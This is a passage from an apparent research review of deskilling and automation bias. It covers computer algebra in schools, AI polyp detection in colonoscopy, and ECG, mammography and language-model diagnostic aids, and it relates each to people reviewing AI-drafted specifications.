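| Estimate √80 | Simplify √80, or find many of its digits | People need to be able to estimate even when they have a calculator |
| Solve ax = 5 for x | Solve ax − 6 = 15 for x | CAS of the time overlooked the case a = 0 |
| Solve x² − 4 = 0 | Solve quadratics that need the general formula | The formula is worth teaching but not testing by hand |

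The third row is the most relevant to overseers. The software would answer x = 5/a, which is right unless a is zero, when there is no solution. Someone who has solved the equation by hand is more likely to remember the exception. The four authors kept this skill specifically because the tool was known to get that kind of problem wrong.

They expected dropping the quadratic formula to be the most controversial proposal. They disagreed about factoring x² + 4x + 4 into (x + 2)². Some thought students needed to practise this by hand to recognise structure in a formula, but Austrian projects with computer algebra had produced some evidence that students could learn to choose a strategy without the corresponding calculation skills.

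Under the proposal, students would also have to maintain the indispensable skills for the rest of their schooling, and teachers could test those skills at any time. Students might also practise harder examples than the ones they would be tested on, to make the basic skills last. The proposal's preferred wording for one type of question was "eliminate the parentheses" rather than "expand", because "expand" hints at which rule to apply. Someone reviewing a specification for a missing clause also has to work without such a hint.

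Herget and colleagues called their list pragmatic and deliberately provocative. They did not test whether students who kept these skills used computer algebra systems better than students who didn't.

### The case for dropping hand skills

Heugl, one of the four authors, argued forcefully for change in an earlier lecture, *The necessary fundamental algebraic competence in the age of Computer Algebra Systems*. Heugl said that mathematics has always progressed by turning difficult work into routine procedures and then automating them, which frees people to think about harder things. Nobody now insists that engineers use logarithm tables or slide rules. Heugl also rejected the argument that routine calculation gives weaker students a feeling of success, because being able to do a pointless task doesn't make it worthwhile.

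Hand calculation also takes time away from the other parts of solving a problem, which are setting it up and interpreting the result. Lessons had concentrated on calculation, and students often couldn't attempt an interesting problem until they had mastered the technique for solving it. Heugl gives the example of a loan of $100,000 at 9% interest, with repayments of $15,000 a year. Austrian pupils traditionally met such problems in tenth grade, because the standard solution uses geometric series and logarithms. With CAS, seventh-graders can write down what happens each year (new debt = old debt × 1.09 − 15,000) and repeat the step until the debt is gone, which takes 11 payments. These pupils practise turning a situation into a precise statement, and they start three years earlier because they don't need logarithms first.

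They also get more practice at judging. Heugl's seventh-graders wrote several formulas for a sum of money after a year's interest, some of them wrong. They then had to find out which were equivalent, for example by subtracting one from another to see whether the difference was zero. This is close to comparing two drafts of a specification. Schneider (2008), in *CAS as a didactical challenge*, likewise favours lower demands on operative skills and higher demands on basic knowledge and reflection.

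Heid's experiment supports this position, since students understood more calculus after spending far less time on hand techniques. The same reasoning suggests that overseers gain more from an afternoon of finding faults in specifications than from an afternoon of writing sorting programs by hand. Anyone who wants overseers to keep coding should have to show that it makes them better at stating or judging what a program must do.

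Heugl recommends a teaching method in which pupils first work through an algorithm to understand it and acquire some basic hand skills, and only then leave the calculation to CAS. He also holds that students need some competence in calculating to develop mathematical concepts at all. Peschek and Schneider, in *How to Identify Basic Knowledge and Basic Skills?*, are sure that students should be able to solve a quadratic equation, but say they do not know whether students should be able to do it without CAS.

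### Could the same sorting work for specifications?

Without help, a reviewer should be able to say whether a given output satisfies a two-line specification, think of a useless program that meets the requirement "the output must be in increasing order", and see the difference between "every customer has an account number" and "there is an account number that every customer has". She can leave software to check syntax and to run a specification against a thousand examples. Writing the program or the proof by hand would count as disputed, because nobody has established whether that practice sustains specification skill.

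The method works less well for specifications than for algebra. Herget and colleagues could judge difficulty roughly by counting steps, so that 30 is harder to factor than 15, but a specification's length is a poor guide to how hard it is to judge. The faulty "exactly once" clause in Bursuc and colleagues' benchmark was short, but its words were in the wrong place. CAS is also very reliable at routine work such as expanding brackets. Some of the faults that Bursuc and colleagues found came from a language model's translations of specifications from one notation to another, although that work looks just as routine, so a reviewer who leaves translation to AI still has to be able to check it.

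The rule behind ax = 5, which is to keep a skill where the tool is weak, applies in principle to AI too. A school could list a calculator's weaknesses and rely on that list until the next model came out. AI systems change faster and their mistakes are harder to list, so a choice of which skills to keep based on this year's failures might soon be out of date.

Herget and colleagues mainly distinguished performing an operation, which they would partly delegate, from choosing a strategy, which they said a calculator cannot do. AI systems now choose strategies too, and can draft the specification. But they can't determine on their own what a person wants, so the strongest case is for keeping the skills people need to state what they want and notice when a draft departs from it. To decide whether to keep the disputed skills, someone would have to train some reviewers with them and others without,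 then compare which group finds more faults.

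## Colonoscopy with and without AI detection

Most people in the calculator and examination studies were students still learning a skill. Colonoscopy provides evidence about people who already had one. In the early 2020s, hospitals in several countries gave experienced doctors AI that helps find growths in the colon. Many of these doctors still did some examinations without it, so researchers can compare their unaided performance before and after the AI arrived.

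During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist (a doctor who examines patients with a camera on a flexible tube) guides the tube to the far end of the colon and then withdraws it slowly, looking for growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can develop into cancer, so the endoscopist removes them. Endoscopists miss 20% to 26% of adenomas in routine practice, and a higher share of those that are flat or very small, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection*.

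Endoscopists seldom learn what they missed, so hospitals judge them by their adenoma detection rate, the percentage of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with high rates are less likely to develop colorectal cancer later. But the rate also depends on how many of the patients have adenomas.

The AI analyses the live video and draws a box on the screen around anything that looks like a polyp, and the endoscopist decides whether it is one. The AI can only mark what appears in the video, so the endoscopist still has to look behind folds and avoid withdrawing the tube too fast.

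### A fall at four Polish centres

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The centres belonged to a trial that turned the AI on or off according to the date, so the endoscopists still did many examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared unaided examinations from roughly three months before and after the introduction. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the AI arrived, to give the endoscopists time to get used to it.

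The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience. Before they began using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). After they began using it, they found at least one in 145 of 648 examinations done without it (22.4%). At their earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients. The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. After adjustment for patients' age and sex and for differences between endoscopists, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69).

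The rate fell at all four centres, and only four endoscopists improved. Detection of the most dangerous growths seems not to have changed, though the numbers are too small to be sure. The endoscopists found cancer in six patients before and eight after, and the average number of advanced adenomas (the larger or more abnormal ones) stayed at about 0.06 per examination.

With the AI on, they found adenomas in 186 of 734 examinations (25.3%). This was slightly lower than their rate before they ever used the AI, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment.

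### What else changed that winter

A randomised trial of deskilling would give AI to some endoscopists and not others, then compare how they perform without it. The Polish trial instead assigned AI by date. This helps to show what AI adds on a given day, but not how months of exposure affect the people using it. To study that effect, Budzyń and colleagues had to compare the autumn with the following winter, and other things had changed besides the AI.

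Poland suspended its colorectal screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the spare capacity to take patients off their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. The median age fell from 62 to 59, and the endoscopists found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over but only 15% of younger ones. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result, but the adjustment used only two age groups, and the researchers did not know the reason for the examination for 37% of patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers differences between the patients a major concern.

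The results weakly suggest a change in the patients. The detection rate with the AI on was lower than expected, as it would be if fewer patients had adenomas. However, endoscopists who had come to rely on the AI might also have done worse with it on. Endoscopists who search less thoroughly should normally find fewer adenomas in each affected patient. That average barely moved, from 1.91 to 1.92, but it is too imprecise to rule out a moderate drop.

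Workload is another possible explanation. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, which could have left the endoscopists tired or short of time. But the count covers only diagnostic examinations, and the screening programme had stopped, so the total workload may have risen much less. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* also found no drop in unaided detection later in the day at a Montreal hospital. Without AI, endoscopists there found adenomas in 39.4% of their first three examinations of the day and 40.9% of later ones. With AI, their rate fell from 49.9% to 39.9%.

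The Polish result also depends heavily on a few people. Detection rates fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five women endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 men, so the women account for about two-thirds of the missing detections. The centres with the highest rates before the AI arrived had the largest falls. Shazia Siddique, interviewed for UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, took this to mean that top performers are most at risk. Regression to the mean could also explain why some centres fell more than others, since a centre that had an unusually good autumn would probably have had a more ordinary winter anyway. It probably doesn't explain why the average across all four centres fell.

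### Skill, effort or attention

Even if the AI did cause the fall, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubted that people with 27 years' experience could lose it in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. The decay rates measured in other fields also make a loss of skill unlikely, because they describe people who stop using a skill completely, while the Polish endoscopists still did 47% of their diagnostic examinations without AI.

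Budzyń and colleagues assume that the endoscopists came to rely on the AI and were less motivated, less focused and less responsible without it, which is a matter of effort more than ability. In a letter, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest instead that endoscopists who trust AI to spot polyps may turn their attention to other parts of the job, such as getting more of the colon into view. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which people's eyes travelled less far when AI was on. They think endoscopists may be waiting for the AI to mark polyps instead of searching for them. That habit could persist when the AI is off.

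The researchers did not have withdrawal times, which would have helped show how much effort the endoscopists made, because someone in a hurry pulls the scope out sooner. A better test would be to pay endoscopists for each known adenoma they find in recordings, with the AI off, before and after they start using it. Using recordings would also rule out a change in patients.

In a commentary quoted in The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, Omer Ahmad called the study the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues more cautiously described their work as hypothesis-generating.

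Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately, and schedule periods of practice with the AI off. Separate measurement makes sense whatever caused the fall. But the Polish results only weakly support the practice periods, because these endoscopists were already working without AI about half the time. If the AI caused the fall, that unaided work didn't prevent it, perhaps because it gave them little feedback on what they missed. An overseer who reviewed every other specification without AI would have the same problem, unless someone could tell her afterwards which faults she had missed.

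### Three years at a Japanese centre

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no such fall at a centre in Japan. From January 2021 to December 2023, the centre had AI in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. The study involved 53 endoscopists, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), and excluded examinations by novices.

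Okumura and colleagues tracked performance with cumulative-sum analysis, which keeps a running total over successive examinations. Each examination adds points if the endoscopist finds an adenoma and subtracts points if she doesn't. The points are set so that the total stays level at a chosen detection rate. A rising total means she is finding adenomas more often than that rate, and a falling total means less often.

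The researchers classed endoscopists as high detectors if their detection rate before the AI was introduced was at least 25%, and as low detectors otherwise. Both groups improved when they used AI. When they worked without it, high detectors still improved, but low detectors showed no significant change. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called the result reassuring, but noted that it came from a single centre and that the study team included developers of the AI system.

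The study doesn't rule out some harm from AI. Endoscopists may improve over three years of practice anyway, and the study had no group that never used AI to show by how much. Without AI, the high detectors might have improved faster, and the low detectors might have improved instead of staying level. Matching made the patients examined with and without AI comparable, but it doesn't show how the same endoscopists would have developed without AI.

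### Were serious growths missed?

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that in the Japanese results, the group without AI had significantly higher detection rates for adenomas of 6 mm or more, adenomas with severely abnormal cells (high-grade adenomas) and invasive cancers. The rate for invasive cancer was more than double that of the AI group. They suggest that AI may distract endoscopists by drawing their attention to trivial polyps.

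If they are right, an endoscopist's adenoma detection rate could rise while she found fewer of the growths that matter most. This harm would occur while the AI is on, so it would not be a loss of unaided skill. Similarly, a reviewer whose AI flagged 30 inconsistent variable names in a specification could miss that it lacked an essential clause.

The Japanese researchers gave the numbers behind these rates in their *Reply to Henry and East*. They had found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it, and 79 high-grade adenomas without AI and 72 with it. The percentages they quote make the gaps look larger: 1.8% against 0.7% for cancers, and 4.6% against 3.0% for high-grade adenomas. These appear to be percentages of all the growths found, not of patients. Each group had 2,356 patients, but 79 is 4.6% of about 1,700. Endoscopists apparently found many more growths with AI, which made the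 serious ones a smaller share of the total. They found 3.4 high-grade adenomas per 100 patients without AI and 3.1 with it, which is nearly the same. The gap in cancers remains, and chance alone would produce one at least that large only about 4% of the time.

The reply attributes the gap mainly to differences between patients that the matching did not remove. This is plausible because the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, and it is hard to believe that boxes around small polyps would often make trained endoscopists overlook something that big. But if more high-risk patients ended up in the rooms without AI, they may also have kept the detection rate there high, especially if the imbalance grew over the three years. Explaining the gap by patient differences therefore slightly weakens the evidence against deskilling.

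### Taking the AI away in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when endoscopists stop using AI. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. The researchers counted examinations in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, because the national registry records this without waiting for laboratory results.

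| Examinations with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced endoscopists, who had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, did better with AI, but the benefit didn't clearly last. When the researchers adjusted for differences between endoscopists, but not between patients, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same in the last phase as in the first (odds ratio 1.03). The experienced group's odds ratio was 0.93, also not a significant change.

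This study is better evidence on lasting deskilling than the Polish one because it follows the same people before and after the AI was removed, but it can't exclude a moderate loss of skill. The confidence interval for the experienced group extends down to 0.76, which would mean a fall from 28% to about 23%. These endoscopists also gained nothing from the AI while they had it. They may have largely ignored it, in which case they had little reason to lose skill.

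The measure may also have missed a loss because it leaves out polyps smaller than 5 mm, which AI is especially good at finding. Much of the fall in Poland may have been in small adenomas, since endoscopists there found as many advanced ones as before. Pedersen and colleagues also averaged over the whole of the last phase, so later recovery could have hidden a drop in the first few weeks, as people got used to working without AI again. They suggest that the Polish fall was temporary, because the endoscopists there were still using AI on other days.

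Budzyń and colleagues had called for randomised crossover trials, in which endoscopists would work with and without AI in a random order. The Norwegian trial used the same order for everyone, so it can't fully separate the effects of AI and time. Evidence of deskilling is still limited. A review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of it in only one study, the Polish one. Another review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, calls the results on deskilling inconsistent.

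Some evidence about beginners is encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with AI later performed better than those who had trained without it. But the study included only six endoscopists, so differences in talent could easily explain the result.

### Why the results differ

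| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19, all experienced | 53, no novices | 13, six of them experienced |
| Centres | Four | One | Three |
| Unaided work while AI was in use | 47% of diagnostic examinations | About half of examinations | None within the study |
| Comparison | Three months before and after AI arrived | Trend over three years | Before AI and after its removal |
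| Unaided detection | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Rose among high detectors, level among low detectors | No significant change |

Doctors in both Poland and Japan did about half of their examinations without AI, so the amount of unaided work can't explain why their results differed. The Norwegians did no unaided examinations within the study while they had AI, and they showed no significant loss. These studies therefore don't suggest that more unaided work protects the skill, but they differ in too many other ways to rule it out.

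Experience doesn't explain the difference either. According to the editorial on the Japanese study, detection rates in Poland fell most among less experienced endoscopists, but Budzyń and colleagues studied only experienced ones. Endoscopists who started with high detection rates improved in Japan, whereas in Poland detection fell most at the centres with the highest rates.

The most concrete candidate explanation is that screening was suspended in Poland in the middle of the study, which affected the mix of patients the endoscopists saw. The length of the comparison could also matter, because one bad winter affects a six-month study much more than a three-year trend.

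Other explanations are more speculative, and nobody has tested them. Unaided detection might drop when AI is first introduced and then recover, which Okumura and colleagues could check in their first few months of data. The Japanese endoscopists might have tried harder because researchers were following their performance as they worked, whereas Budzyń and colleagues collected their data afterwards. Good habits might be easier to keep up when the availability of AI depends on the room rather than the day.

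A change in the patients examined or a lapse in attention would explain the fall in the Polish detection rate more easily than a lasting loss of skill, which seems unlikely to be the main cause. A lapse in attention would still harm patients.

### What AI adds when it is available

The Polish results also raise the possibility that trials have overstated the benefits of AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI increased the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If using AI makes endoscopists worse at working without it, part of this increase may reflect poorer performance in the control groups, because the same endoscopists may have examined some patients with AI and others without it. Zhou replies that one would have to check, for each trial, whether the endoscopists working without AI had been exposed to it.

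*Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) largely avoided this problem by randomising whole facilities of the US Veterans Health Administration. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 facilities that received AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the 97 that did not. The facilities with AI therefore gained about five percentage points relative to the others, where endoscopists were not using AI at work and so had no reason to become dependent on it.

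The gain is smaller than in the earlier trials, which may have exaggerated the benefit. It may also be smaller because endoscopists didn't use the AI every time. In a survey of 124 of them, about three-quarters said they used it in more than 80% of screening and surveillance examinations, and a quarter worried about relying on it too much (*AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, GI & Hepatology News).

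The trial measured performance with AI available. It can't show whether unaided performance changed, because the researchers had no record of which examinations used the AI. They could have tested this by switching the AI off for a few weeks at the 42 facilities and comparing the results with those from the other 97. That opportunity is disappearing because the Veterans Health Administration has since decided to buy the devices for all its facilities.

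## Electrocardiogram and image-reading aids in clinical training

Some medical aids offer a conclusion, unlike the AI used in colonoscopy, which draws a box around something and leaves the endoscopist to decide what it is. Many of the machines that record an electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity, print a diagnosis above the trace. Newer software suggests how suspicious a mammogram looks, or which disease would explain a patient's symptoms. An AI checker that marks a specification as complete also gives a conclusion. Trainee doctors see such conclusions, some of them wrong, while they are still learning to reach their own.

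### When the printed diagnosis is wrong

Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003), in *Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error*, asked 30 residents (doctors in specialist training) to read some ECGs with the computer's interpretation and others without it. Seeing a correct interpretation raised the residents' accuracy from 53% to 68%. Seeing a wrong one lowered their accuracy from 57% to 48%, though this drop could be due to chance.

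The effect of wrong advice is clearer in how often residents made the same mistake as the computer: 35% of the time when they hadn't seen its interpretation and 68% of the time when they had. The 35% shows that residents make some of these mistakes on their own, so the computer's advice doesn't account for the whole 68%.

A later ECG experiment, *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017), found that readers were substantially less accurate when they saw a single wrong proposal. Their confidence was only weakly related to their scores, so it would be a poor guide to which readings should be checked again.

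A wrong computer interpretation can change what doctors recommend even if they read the ECG the same way. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, Southern and Arnsten (2009) showed 105 residents the same ECG, with or without a wrong computer interpretation. The interpretation didn't affect how residents read the ECG, but 30% of those who saw it recommended a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of the others.

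*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a similar pattern among residents in breast imaging. In 19.4% of the cases they categorised correctly despite a wrong AI estimate, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI. A reviewer might likewise notice that a specification lacks a clause and approve it anyway because the AI recommended approval. A test that only asked the reviewer to list faults would not detect this.

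These mistakes also affect patients' treatment. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* examined 988 patients in Swedish primary care in whom ECG software had reported one of these two heart rhythm disorders. The software was wrong about 89 of them. Doctors corrected 53 of the errors but missed the other 36, and as a result 12 patients received blood-thinning drugs inappropriately.

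### Does experience protect people?

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes in detail an experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly from a new AI system, but the researchers had invented the system and chosen the ratings themselves. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

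| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the advice was good, so a hospital that tested them only with the help of an accurate system would hardly notice the difference in experience. When the advice was bad, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the least experienced, but they still got over half the mammograms wrong.

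The drop probably overstates the effect of the advice. The two columns cover different mammograms, and the ones with wrong suggestions may have been harder. The study didn't include readings without a suggestion, which would have shown whether they were. Radiologists might also be more careful with real patients, and might trust a system less after seeing it fail as often as this one did.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery), inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it. The figure fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. These percentages come from 30 readings per group, so the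 lack of change among the most experienced readers is a rough estimate.

Both experiments suggest that people who know a task well are better at resisting wrong advice about it. This gives overseers a reason to keep their unaided skill even if they never expect to work unaided. Never-skilling could also make automation bias worse, because people who never become experienced would remain in the group most swayed by wrong advice. However, the very experienced readers may have differed in other ways, such as having more authority or having seen more software fail.

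*Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* analysed 159,630 ECGs from ordinary practice and found that doctors had changed about 30% of the automated reports. Doctors with less than 15 years' experience changed 25%, those with 16 to 23 years changed 42%, and those with more than 36 years changed 28%. These rates don't show who was best at catching errors, because some of the changes may have been mistakes.

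An aid can also mislead readers by failing to flag a problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without AI and 39% with it. Someone checking a specification for a missing clause faces much the same risk, because nothing on the page marks the gap and the lack of an AI warning can be mistaken for a sign that nothing is missing.

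### Advice from language models

A suggested BI-RADS category is a single claim that the radiologist can check against the image. But language models give a diagnosis and fluent reasons for it, and checking those reasons can take as much work as making the diagnosis.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is the most relevant randomised trial. Its 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. They worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's advice. Half received the advice unaltered, while the other half received advice with serious errors that the researchers had planted for three of the cases. Doctors given the unaltered advice scored 85% on average, and those given the altered advice scored 73%.

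The AI's errors misled the doctors even though they didn't have to look at its advice and had been taught about AI's weaknesses. Untrained doctors might have done even worse, but the trial didn't include any, so it can't show whether the course helped.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors diagnosed complex written cases with conventional resources, and half of them could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, although GPT-4 scored 92% on its own. The trial didn't establish why GPT-4 helped the doctors so little, but they may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions. Deferring less would have helped the doctors who received planted errors, but it could have made these doctors' results worse, so both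 groups needed to be able to tell good advice from bad.

Committing to an answer first did not stop radiography students from following an AI's bad advice. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* recorded their answers before and after they saw the AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.0 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 9.6 points when it was wrong.

This is a reason for caution about having a reviewer write worked examples before she reads a draft specification. After reading it, she may decide that her examples were wrong. But an example gives her something definite to check the draft against, whereas a student looking at an X-ray may have had only an impression.

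At the rates in that study, an AI that is right more than about 42% of the time improves the students' average accuracy. Hospitals can therefore have good reason to use an aid that sometimes misleads people. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, also described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 screened. But a gain in average accuracy is less reassuring for someone whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes.

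### Why this is not evidence of skill loss

Tsai's residents read ECGs less accurately with a wrong computer interpretation than with none. This happened within a single experiment, so they can't have lost the ability to read ECGs. The breast-screening readers likewise found more of the missed cancers as soon as they worked without prompts. Both groups had the skill but either didn't use it or gave the tool's opinion more weight than their own.

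Discussions of AI in medicine often blur the distinction between automation bias and deskilling. *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography* (Bennett, Wild and colleagues, 2026), a position statement on heart ultrasound, discusses automation bias under the heading of deskilling. To address deskilling, it recommends education in data literacy, interpreting AI models and quality assurance. This might help people question an AI's output, but it wouldn't keep them in practice at reading scans.

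Greengrass treats clinicians who drop a correct judgement after wrong AI advice as evidence of mis-skilling. This also goes beyond what the experiments show. A doctor who accepts a wrong answer has learned something false only if she later makes the same mistake without the AI's advice.

ECGs would suit a study of skill retention because a hospital could hide the computer's interpretation. It could randomly assign new residents to work for a year with the interpretation visible or hidden, while cardiologists checked every reading. Both groups would read a set of ECGs without help at the start and a new set at the end, when they would also read some ECGs with wrong interpretations attached. If the residents who had worked with the interpretation did worse than the others without it, they would have lost skill or learned less. If they did equally well without it but accepted more of the wrong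 interpretations, they would have kept the skill but acquired a habit of deferring to the computer.

*Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence on retention only in the Polish study, but the review's author selected studies by judgement and didn't claim to have found them all. Okumura and colleagues and Pedersen and colleagues also measured unaided performance after exposure to AI. But all three studies concern colonoscopy, and the review found nothing comparable for ECGs, mammograms or diagnosis with a language model.

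### The case for upskilling

Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026) expect AI to make doctors more skilled. In *From de-skilling to up-skilling*, they argue that doctors learn a little each time they have to confirm or override an AI suggestion. They think deskilling becomes a serious concern only once AI performs a task entirely on its own, although they regard never-skilling as a greater long-term threat.

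The argument is strongest where people otherwise get little feedback. A radiologist may report on a scan and never learn whether she was right, because the patient goes on to another department or hospital, so she can repeat a mistake for years. Senior colleagues can correct a trainee, but only on the few cases they have time to discuss. An aid can respond to every case within seconds, while the trainee still remembers her reasoning. When its reading differs from hers, she has a reason to look again. On this view, a few months with a good aid may teach more than years of practice without feedback.

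Oettl and colleagues support this with *Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025), a study of eight radiology residents. The residents scored the severity of COVID-19 pneumonia on 150 chest X-rays from 0 to 18. They scored 50 without AI, 50 with AI available at the click of a button, and 50 with the AI's scores always visible. They made smaller errors in both AI conditions. Agreement between residents, on a measure where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.67 without AI to 0.81 when its scores were always visible.

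Residents scored better with help from an AI that scores better than the average radiologist, but nobody tested them without AI afterwards, so the result doesn't show that they learned anything. Their higher agreement with each other isn't evidence of learning either, since eight people who all copied the AI would agree perfectly.

Savardi and colleagues also looked at the residents' errors when the AI was wrong. When the AI was off by two to three points, the residents' errors grew roughly in step with the AI's. When it was off by more than three, the residents' errors stopped growing and averaged a little under three points. The residents seem to have noticed the AI's large errors and followed its moderate ones, much as students using a rigged calculator were more suspicious of an age of 114 than of 60. This result measures resistance to automation bias, although Savardi and colleagues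 describe it as resilience to deskilling.

### Trainees tested without the AI

Several experiments test what trainees can do after learning with AI. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students*, Alkattan, Alreshaid and colleagues (2026) randomly split students into two groups for an hour's teaching on finding tooth decay in X-rays. Both groups had the same teacher and the same 20 X-rays, but one group also saw the AI's coloured markings on them. The next day, 79 students took a test without AI. Those taught with AI scored 27.7 out of 60 on average, and the others scored 27.4.

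Alkattan and colleagues correctly conclude that the AI didn't harm students' independent reading, but neither group had improved since a test four weeks before the lesson, so there was no learning for the AI to help or hinder. They also credit the AI with making students more efficient. The AI group finished the final test three minutes sooner than the other group, but it had already been 2.6 minutes faster before the lesson.

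*Multi-view AI output variability as a teaching resource* (Fu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with a longer follow-up, in which 52 ultrasound residents were taught to judge how likely a thyroid lump is to be cancerous. The study's AI sometimes gave different answers for two images of the same lump. In one group, the teacher used these disagreements to start a discussion in which residents compared the images, looked for the cause and defended a final judgement. The other group discussed the same cases without the AI's answers.

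| Average number correct out of 20 | Taught with AI disagreements | Taught without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before the session | 11.6 | 11.5 |
| Immediately afterwards | 14.2 | 12.5 |
| Four weeks later | 12.5 | 11.7 |

The AI group was clearly ahead immediately after the session, when residents judged each case before seeing any AI output. Four weeks later its lead had shrunk to 0.7 cases, which was no longer statistically significant, and it had kept about a third of its original gain. If Fu and colleagues had tested residents only on the first day, the method would have looked much more effective than it did a month later.

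The study design can't separate the AI's contribution from the teacher's, because only one group received prompts about comparing images. A teacher could probably start the same discussion with two conflicting human readings. Still, trainees practice explaining why an answer might be wrong, which reviewers of specifications also have to do. A teacher could give reviewers two AI drafts of the same specification and ask them to find an input for which the drafts specify different behavior.

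Other results are mixed. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a trial in which 12 residents learned to read breast ultrasound. Those who learned with a computer aid scored 52 on average, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, medical students who trained with AI improved at spotting hip fractures, especially if they had started with low scores. In another study, students who used AI did no better than a control group at reading chest X-rays. The hip fracture students had practised on 100 cases and the chest X-ray students on only 15, and chest X-rays can show many more kinds of abnormality.

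*ChatGPT-4o with faculty guidance outperforms AI-only and traditional learning in ultrasonography training* reports a randomised trial with first-year ultrasound residents. Residents who used the chatbot and then discussed the material with a teacher scored highest. The exam came soon after the training, so the trial doesn't show whether the advantage lasted.

The upskilling argument also depends on the quality of the feedback. An AI's opinion can differ from the patient's actual outcome, and a beginner is poorly placed to tell when it is wrong. If the inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment had treated the AI's suggestions as correct answers, they would have learned the wrong answer in nearly a third of the later cases. Feedback from a biopsy or an expert panel's agreed reading avoids this problem but arrives later and costs more.

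The residents in Savardi's study said they used the AI mainly for feedback and preferred to see its score after forming their own. Scoring first at least makes them attempt each case, and it leaves a record of their unaided judgment. A hospital that kept those first scores could follow each trainee's progress without a separate test, although trainees who knew help was coming might not try as hard.

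## Students practising mathematics and reading with AI chatbots

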